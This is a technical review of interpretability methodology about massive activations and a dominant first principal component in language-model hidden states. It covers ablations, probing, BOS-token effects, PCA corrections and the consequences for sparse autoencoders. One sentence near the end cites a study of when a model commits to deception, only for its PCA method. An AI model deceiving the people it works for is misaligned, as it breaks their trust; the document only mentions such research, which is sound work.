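In 2024, Yu and colleagues traced massive activations to individual weights in early MLPs. In 2026, Delisle and Tan tested the early MLPs with a narrower edit, computing PC1 in a middle layer and removing only that direction from the output of one earlier MLP. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing it in layer 1 (counting from 0) raised the loss from 2.60 to 10.91, while removing a random perpendicular direction left the loss at 2.60. In Qwen-2.5-7B, removing PC1 in layer 3 raised the loss from 2.58 to 10.11.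 Restoring the original PC1 value in the middle layer barely lowered Llama's loss and slightly raised Qwen's, so the layers in between must already depend on that direction.

The two studies point to different layers in closely related Llama models. Removing the MLP output in layer 0 prevented the massive activations in LLaMA3-8B, but in Llama-3.1-8B the largest MLP output along PC1 came from layer 1. Both results could be right if layer 0 prepares the BOS vector and layer 1 amplifies it, but neither study tested this.

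Early MLPs may not fully explain the dominant component in every model. In GPT-2 and two Gemma-2 models, removing PC1 from either of the two earlier MLPs with the largest output along it barely changed the loss. The older Gemma 7B gets its dominant direction because its BOS vector is already long at the embedding, the input to the first layer, and the model shrinks the other tokens' vectors.

### PC1 share by layer and text length

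Delisle and Tan followed the centred PC1 share through Pythia-160M and compared it with three untrained copies, which had random weights.

| Point in the network | PC1 share, trained | PC1 share, untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 5.0% | 4.5–4.9% |
| Layer 0 | 9.8% | 4.4–4.6% |
| Layer 1 | 21.0% | 4.2–4.9% |
| Layer 2 | 59.4% | 3.9–5.0% |
| Layer 3 | 92.7% | 3.8–4.9% |
| Layer 6 | 92.4% | 3.8–4.4% |
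| Layer 9 | 78.1% | 4.1–4.6% |
| Layer 10 | 45.4% | 4.0–4.5% |
| Layer 11 | 64.0% | 4.1–4.4% |
| After final normalization | 6.0% | 3.9–4.1% |

Training creates the dominant component, since it never exceeds about 5% in untrained copies with the same architecture. The rise over the first four layers is more gradual than the jump in LLaMA2-7B.

The drop from 64.0% to 6.0% at the end probably comes from normalization, which gives every token's vector a similar size before applying its learned scales. An affected token then loses the extreme length that made it dominate. PCA on the same model and texts could therefore give PC1 shares that differ by a factor of about ten, depending on whether it is run just before or just after this step.

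The PC1 share also falls as texts get longer, but raising the length limit doesn't always make the texts longer. When Delisle and Tan raised the limit from 128 to 512 tokens for separate Wikipedia passages, the total number of tokens grew by only a third, because many passages were short. The PC1 share fell only slightly, from 92.4% to 91.1%.

### What PC1 encodes

In layer 12 of Pythia-1.4B, a token's value along PC1 has a correlation above 0.999 with the length of its hidden state. A few tokens with enormous values on both measures largely determine this correlation, so it would be close to 1 even if PC1 had little to do with length among ordinary tokens. The correlation is just as high when the first position is excluded, but Pythia-1.4B also has extreme tokens at later positions.

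How strongly PC1 appears to be linked to word frequency depends on the statistic used. In the same layer, the rank correlation between a token's frequency and its absolute value along PC1 is about 0.55 after the first position and −0.62 at the first position. But a linear regression on PC1 explains 0.2% of the variance in log frequency, and no more than 1.4% in any of the eight models tested. A few huge values can hide a trend among the rest in a regression on the raw values, but they have less effect on a rank correlation because it ignores how extreme they are.

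PC1 predicts log position somewhat better, explaining 17% to 26% of its variance. In Llama-3.1-8B, it also explains 32% of the variance in how unexpected the next token is. We would expect both results if PC1 mostly marks the first token, since the token after BOS is hard to predict. The best of 32 random directions did about as well, probably because PC1 is so large that many directions pick up part of it. Random directions perpendicular to PC1 did much worse.

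Delisle and Tan also trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from the activations. The four tasks were predicting the sentiment of film reviews, the sentiment of product reviews, the topic of news articles and the emotion in short messages. Each probe used the average activation over up to 64 tokens. In a separate test, they deleted PC1 inside the running model by replacing every token's value along it with the overall average. The table compares the results, with loss in nats per predicted token.

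| Model | Probe accuracy, full activation | Probe accuracy, PC1 removed | Probe accuracy, PC1 alone | Loss, unedited | Loss, PC1 deleted | Loss, position-specific mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 38.2% | 3.93 | 4.73 | 3.93 |
| Pythia-160M | 79.2% | 79.2% | 38.6% | 3.98 | 4.20 | 4.05 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 83.9% | 83.9% | 38.7% | 3.15 | 3.69 | 3.29 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86.0% | 86.0% | 39.7% | 2.97 | 3.38 | 3.27 |
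| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.4% | 86.4% | 38.4% | 2.60 | 4.61 | 2.60 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 86.2% | 86.3% | 38.7% | 2.58 | 8.44 | 4.44 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 86.0% | 86.0% | 39.7% | 3.00 | 3.19 | 3.01 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 86.4% | 86.6% | 39.8% | 2.76 | 3.09 | 2.76 |

Random guessing would average about 35% on these tasks, so PC1 alone is nearly useless for them. Removing PC1 from the full activation never changes accuracy by more than 0.2 points, so it contributes almost nothing to recognizing topic, sentiment or emotion, even though it accounts for most of the variance.

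The dominant component (PC1) holds some information about position. Removing it lowers the share of variance in log position that a linear regression can explain from 95% to 74% in Llama-3.1-8B, and from 99% to 83% in GPT-2.

Deleting PC1 while the model runs harms it far more than one would expect from the probes. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the deletion raised the loss from 2.58 to 8.44, meaning the typical probability of the correct next token became about 350 times smaller. Removing a random direction raised the loss by no more than 0.013 in any model.

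The last column reconciles the two results. For it, Delisle and Tan replaced each token's PC1 value with the average value *at that position*, which puts a large constant back at the start of the text. This returned the loss almost to its original level in GPT-2, Llama-3.1-8B and the two Gemma models. These models depend on the large value at the first token but hardly use its variation between texts. Similarly, LLaMA2-7B worked normally when Sun and colleagues set its massive activations to their averages.

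Recovery was only partial in Qwen and the Pythia models, at about two-thirds of the damage in Qwen-2.5-7B and a quarter in Pythia-6.9B. This is probably because some massive activations in these models occur at later positions that vary between texts, so an average over texts is too small at the affected tokens and too large at the others.

### Why one study found hundreds of components in Llama

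*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) studied how 25 models represent a word's identity and grammatical form. In the middle layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a single principal component explained at least 90% of the variance. In Llama-3.1-8B, it took 240 components to explain 50%, 727 for 70% and 2,051 for 90%. The largest activations were about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama. The Llama variance figures appear to conflict with those of Delisle and Tan, who measured a PC1 share of 96.6% in the middle layer of the same model.

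The difference probably comes from which tokens each study included. Li and Subramani used only the hidden states of nouns, verbs and adjectives, taking the last token when a word was split. Llama's tokenizer adds a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token by default. That token holds the massive activations but isn't a word, so it would never enter their sample. Qwen's tokenizer adds no such token, so the first word of a sentence takes the first position and can bring massive activations into the sample.

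This explanation is an inference, because Li and Subramani do not state how they handled BOS tokens, but other results support it. GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B, which also have no BOS token by default, needed only one component in their middle layers. When Delisle and Tan left out the first position in Llama-3.1-8B, its PC1 share fell to 2.9%.

A small number of first words in the sample could produce the Qwen result. If one sampled word in 100 had a value of 8,000 in a coordinate that was otherwise near zero, that coordinate's variance would be about 634,000. The other 1,535 coordinates would need a typical standard deviation of nearly 7 to bring its share of the total variance below 90%.

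The component counts therefore can't establish that Qwen compresses its representations of words much more than Llama does. In the middle layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B where one component explained at least 90% of the variance, a linear probe still identified a word's grammatical form with 95.9% accuracy, compared with 97.4% in Llama.

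## Which corrections work, and what do they cost?

The right correction depends on where the large values are. The table lists the main options.

| Correction | What the researcher does | What it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Centring | Subtracts the mean hidden state | A coordinate with the same large value at every token |
| Standardization | Centres, then divides each coordinate by its standard deviation | Coordinates with unusually high variance |
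| All-but-the-top | Centres, then deletes the first few principal components | Any direction with very high variance |
| Ranks | Replaces each number in a hidden state with its rank within that hidden state | Extreme values in similarity scores |
| Dropping tokens | Leaves out the first position or special tokens | Massive activations in known places |
| Norm filtering | Leaves out tokens with hidden states far longer than the median | Massive activations at any position |
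| Unit-norm scaling | Divides each hidden state by its own length | Tokens with very long hidden states |
| Clipping | Caps values beyond a chosen limit | Single extreme values |
| Whitening | Divides the data along each principal component by the standard deviation there | All differences in variance between directions |
| Setting PC1 aside | Subtracts PC1, analyses the rest, then adds PC1 back | A dominant direction that the model still needs |

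PCA already centres the data, so centring it beforehand can't lower PC1's share of the variance, although it does help with cosine similarity. Whitening gives every component the same variance, so no component dominates afterwards.

### The corrections in the LLaMA2-7B illustration

In the LLaMA2-7B illustration, one token in 128 carries two huge values, and PC1 has 98.5% of the variance. The same assumptions give these PC1 shares after correction:

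| Correction | PC1 share |
|---|---|
| None, or centring alone | 98.5% |
| Clipping at three standard deviations | 83% |
| Unit-norm scaling | 0.8% |
| Standardization | 0.05% |
| Leaving out the affected tokens | 0.02% |

After standardization, each of the 4,096 coordinates has a variance of 1. The two massive coordinates rise and fall together, so they form a single component, PC1, with a variance of 2. This is 2/4,096 of the total variance, or about 0.05%.

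Clipping does badly because the huge values inflate the standard deviation that sets the limit. The coordinate that reaches 2,556.8 has a standard deviation of about 225, so a limit of three standard deviations still allows values of almost 700. A limit based on the median size of the values would avoid this.

*PRISM* (2026), a study of how hidden states change during reasoning, subtracts each layer's mean and divides the whole layer by a single measure of its overall size. This makes layers comparable before a joint PCA, but unlike standardizing each dimension, it leaves PC1's share of the variance within each layer unchanged.

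### What standardization costs

Standardization works well in the illustration because the huge values lie on two coordinates. If we rotated the space so that the same direction was spread evenly over all 4,096 coordinates, every coordinate would have about the same standard deviation. Standardization would then divide them all by about the same number, and PC1 would still explain 98.5% of the variance. Real models tend to have their extreme values on individual coordinates, so this is rarely a serious problem, but PCA after standardization depends on the coordinate system, unlike ordinary PCA.

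Standardization also enlarges coordinates with low variance. If a coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.01, its values become 100 times as large, whether they carry a weak signal or only noise. In a coordinate with massive activations, standardization shrinks the differences between ordinary values. If those values vary by 0.5 and the coordinate's overall standard deviation is 225, the differences fall to about 0.002 and practically disappear from the analysis.

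Standardizing coordinates before PCA discards differences in scale, some of which may matter to the model. Later layers apply fixed weights to the hidden state, so a coordinate that varies more can influence them more. Standardized PCA describes correlations between coordinates but is a poor guide to how strongly each signal reaches the next layer.

### A test against human judgements

In 2021, Timkey and van Schijndel tested four corrections on GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet by measuring the rank correlation between each model's word similarity scores and human ratings, layer by layer. The ratings came from four datasets in which people had judged how similar or related two words were, with 4,577 usable pairs in total. They represented each word by the average of its hidden states over 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences.

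Standardization worked best, improving results in every layer except BERT's early ones. Centring alone helped in most models but failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three coordinates have such high variance that they still determine which pairs look similar. Using ranks improved results in every layer of every model, though often by less than standardization did. Ranks require no corpus statistics, so they are convenient for comparing just a few vectors.

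All-but-the-top, which Mu and Viswanath proposed in 2018 for fixed word vectors, was less predictable. They suggested deleting about one component per 100 coordinates, or seven in these models. This generally worked, but the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2 still matched human ratings poorly. In RoBERTa, deleting only the first component worked better, so deleting seven probably removed useful information too. In GPT-2's last layer, no number of deleted components made a significant difference.

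Earlier work had suggested that the last layers lose general information about word meaning as they specialize in prediction. The corrections changed this conclusion, because after correction these layers matched human ratings about as well as the middle layers, and sometimes better.

This is good evidence for standardizing before computing similarities. It's weaker evidence about PCA on individual tokens, because averaging hundreds of occurrences of a word dilutes any massive activation that appears in only a few of them.

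### Leaving tokens out

When a few tokens cause the problem, the simplest remedy is to leave them out and refit PCA. Delisle and Tan did this for the middle layers of several models, using texts of up to 128 tokens. The table gives PC1's share of the variance for each fit.

| Model | All tokens | Without the first position | Without special tokens as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
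| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no BOS added | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, no BOS added | 8.8% | 8.7% | 8.7% |

Dropping the first position removes almost all of the distortion in GPT-2 and in Llama with its usual BOS token. It barely helps in Pythia and Qwen, because other tokens also have massive activations.

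The Llama result depends on the BOS token. Without it, PC1 still explains 91.3% of the variance after the first position is dropped, so massive activations must also occur later in the text. *House of Cards* (2024) describes a similar shift in Mistral-7B. Without a BOS token, the massive activations appear at the first full stop rather than the first position. With BOS at the start, they appear at BOS instead. If BOS comes after the full stop, they appear at both tokens. A script that always drops the first position can therefore work with one tokenizer setting and fail with another.

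In Gemma-2-2B, by contrast, the dominant component largely disappears when there is no BOS token. Dropping the first position when BOS is present helps little, probably because of padding. Delisle and Tan dropped the first entry of the array, which would leave the BOS token in place if padding tokens came before a short text. With a 512-token limit, dropping that entry left Gemma's PC1 share unchanged at 70.8%, which fits this explanation. Identifying special tokens by token ID is safer than relying on their expected position.

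Norm filtering removes tokens with unusually large hidden states, without needing to know their positions in advance. In the early and middle layers of Qwen3-8B-Base that Delisle and Tan tested, about 0.8% of tokens had norms more than 20 times the median. Removing them cut PC1's share of the variance from 99.7% to 2.9% in layer 7 and from 99.1% to 2.5% in layer 18. The cutoff has to suit the layer, however. In layer 30, a cutoff of 20 times the median removed no tokens and left PC1 at 75%, while 10 times the median reduced it to 8%.

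Cosine similarity can remain high even after the first token is left out. In GPT-2's layers 2 to 11, Timkey and van Schijndel found a mean cosine similarity of 0.623 between tokens in other positions. Those tokens share a large offset, which centring can remove.

In vision transformers, changing the model can also help. In DINOv2-base, an image model that Delisle and Tan tested, PC1 explained 96.2% of the variance across image patches. It explained only 4.0% in a version trained with "registers", extra tokens that can hold massive activations. Adding a register to the existing model and redirecting 50 neurons to it had the same effect, but redirecting only two left PC1's share at 76%.

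### What happens to later analysis

An uncorrected PC1 can also distort methods that come after PCA. Delisle and Tan studied sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which learn a large set of directions, called features, and rebuild each hidden state from a few of them. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to something meaningful, and often judge an SAE by the share of variance it explains.

Let w be the PC1 share, and let U stand for the fraction of variance that the SAE leaves unexplained. The total error is a weighted average:

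U_total = w · U_PC1 + (1 − w) · U_rest

SAEs rebuild PC1 almost perfectly because it has so much of the variance. With U_PC1 close to zero,

U_rest ≈ U_total / (1 − w)

For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33.0% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. The unexplained fraction was therefore about 890 times smaller for total variance than for variance outside PC1. Across nine models, the formula matched the measured ratio to within 0.2%.

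PC1 also distorts feature selection. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the model's loss rose when they removed each one. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 had no close match after they retrained the SAE from a different random initialization. Many combinations of features can add up to PC1, and each training run finds a different one. Removing one feature from such a combination raises the loss a lot, so these arbitrary features rank near the top.

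#### Setting PC1 aside

One correction is to subtract PC1 from each centred activation, train the SAE on what remains, and add PC1 back to the output. Adding it back preserves the constant that the model depends on, which avoids the damage that deleting PC1 can cause. In some models, the top features had recurred less often than features in general. The correction raised the share of the top 50 features with a match in another run in all of these models, from a range of 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The error outside PC1 fell in every model, by 0.8% to 33.9%.

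Removing one component was usually enough. In Pythia-160M, removing PC1 raised the matching share from 4% to 86%, and removing up to 50 components never raised it above 90%.

The improvement has limits. About half of all features fail to recur between runs, with or without the correction. Classifying texts with the 20 most informative features gave almost the same average accuracy either way. In a test of whether the top features could switch a model's preference between "is" and "are", the correction raised the success rate from 0% to 37.5% in Pythia-1.4B but only to 2.0% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

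For an existing SAE, Delisle and Tan suggest leaving features that align with PC1 out of the ranking, which requires no retraining. After this change, 77.5% to 96% of the top 50 features recurred across runs.

#### Whitening, norm filtering and unit-norm scaling

Another experiment compared several ways of preparing activations from Qwen-2.5-7B. The last column shows the model's loss when the SAE's output replaces the original activations.

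| Preparation | Unexplained, total | Unexplained outside PC1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond centring | 0.040% | 32.3% | 2.505 |
| PC1 set aside | 0.025% | 20.2% | 2.465 |
| Whitening | 0.096% | 19.6% | 2.465 |
| Coordinate normalization | 0.059% | 47.4% | 2.656 |
| Norm filtering during training | 31.5% | 25,329% | 2.866 |

Whitening did slightly better than setting PC1 aside on the variance outside PC1. But its total error was 2.4 times that of the standard SAE, because whitening makes errors along PC1 count for much less during training. The loss was the same for both methods. In GPT-2, whitening gave a slightly higher loss than the standard SAE.

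Norm filtering did very badly here because the SAE was trained without the high-norm hidden states but had to reconstruct them in the test. An error above 100% is worse than always predicting the mean. On ordinary tokens, the filtered SAE did as well as the others in GPT-2 but worse in Qwen. Norm filtering is a good choice only when the analysis can ignore the affected tokens.

Coordinate normalization, which subtracts the average of a vector's own entries and then scales the vector to unit length, increased the error in Qwen. Unit-norm scaling alone barely changed the error outside PC1 in GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B. But measuring the error on normalized vectors does make the total error a better guide to the error outside PC1. For OpenAI's published GPT-2 SAEs, the error outside PC1 was 10.9 times the total error in the original space, but only 1.03 times in the normalized space.

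### How recent studies handle it

A correction may barely change the result. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, plotted hidden states from GPT-2 Large and LLaMa-7B. They usually left out the first position because its long vectors would have hidden all other patterns. In plots of how hidden states change with position, they kept it and scaled every vector to unit length instead. Scaling made almost no difference for GPT-2 and gave slightly clearer plots for LLaMa. They did not centre the data before PCA, so their leading component can partly reflect the average hidden state. Uncentred PCA works for showing shapes, but its variance figures would not be ordinary PC1 shares.

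A correction can change one result but not another from the same data. In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) separated the representation of a word such as "walk" into a part for the word, a part for its grammatical class, and a part specific to the combination. They ran the analysis with and without dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation to correct for rogue dimensions. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, the correction hardly changed the share specific to the combination, which went from 0.238 to 0.242, but it reduced the overlap between the word part and the class direction from 0.0234 to 0.0055. In their BabyLM models, which were trained on much less text, the correction hardly changed any of these figures.

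In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) ranked eight models by how many dimensions their hidden states effectively use. As a check, they clipped the five coordinates with the highest variance at three standard deviations, and the rankings did not change. This suggests that outlier dimensions did not distort the rankings at the last layer, where they made their main measurements and where the largest coordinate had only about 9% of the variance on average. It doesn't show whether rankings would hold in the middle layers, where they found almost all the variance in one direction in all eight models. Clipping at three standard deviations would also be too weak for massive activations like those in the LLaMA2-7B illustration.

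### Comparing prompts at one later position

Some study designs largely avoid the problem. Suppose a researcher writes pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a statement is true, and takes one hidden state from each prompt, at the last token. The sample contains no hidden states from the first position, and if the last token is an ordinary word, it probably contains no massive activations either. Subtracting the mean before PCA removes any large value that is the same at that position in every prompt.

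*The Point of No Return* (2026), a study of when a model commits to deception, similarly fits PCA only to the last layer's hidden states at the end of each sentence. The researchers also subtract the state at the end of the previous sentence to see what has changed. These states may still include massive activations, because sentences usually end in a full stop, and in some models the first full stop carries massive activations.

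Subtraction is less reliable than avoiding the tokens that have massive activations. Sun and colleagues found that these activations are nearly constant, but the largest one in LLaMA2-7B still had a standard deviation of 141 across texts. If its values in two texts are independent, they would typically differ by about 200, compared with less than 1 for an ordinary coordinate.

### A checking procedure

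1. Record the layer, the text length, whether the tokenizer adds BOS, and whether PCA centres the data. Report the PC1 share with them.
2. List the tokens with the longest hidden states and the coordinates with the highest variance. Plot those coordinates token by token to see whether they are large throughout or only at a few tokens.
3. If a few tokens are responsible, remove them by length and not just by position. Check that the cutoff actually removes them in the layer being studied, then recompute the mean and refit PCA.
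4. If a few coordinates still dominate, standardize and compare the results with the unstandardized ones. Report both if they differ.
5. Test whether an apparent feature of meaning is really a feature of position by adding a short prefix. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026), the researchers put "1." before sentences beginning with "I". The SAE features that had fired on the pronoun moved to the new first token.
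6. If the result will go back into the model, keep PC1 and restore it afterwards. For any reconstruction, report the error outside PC1 as well as the total.
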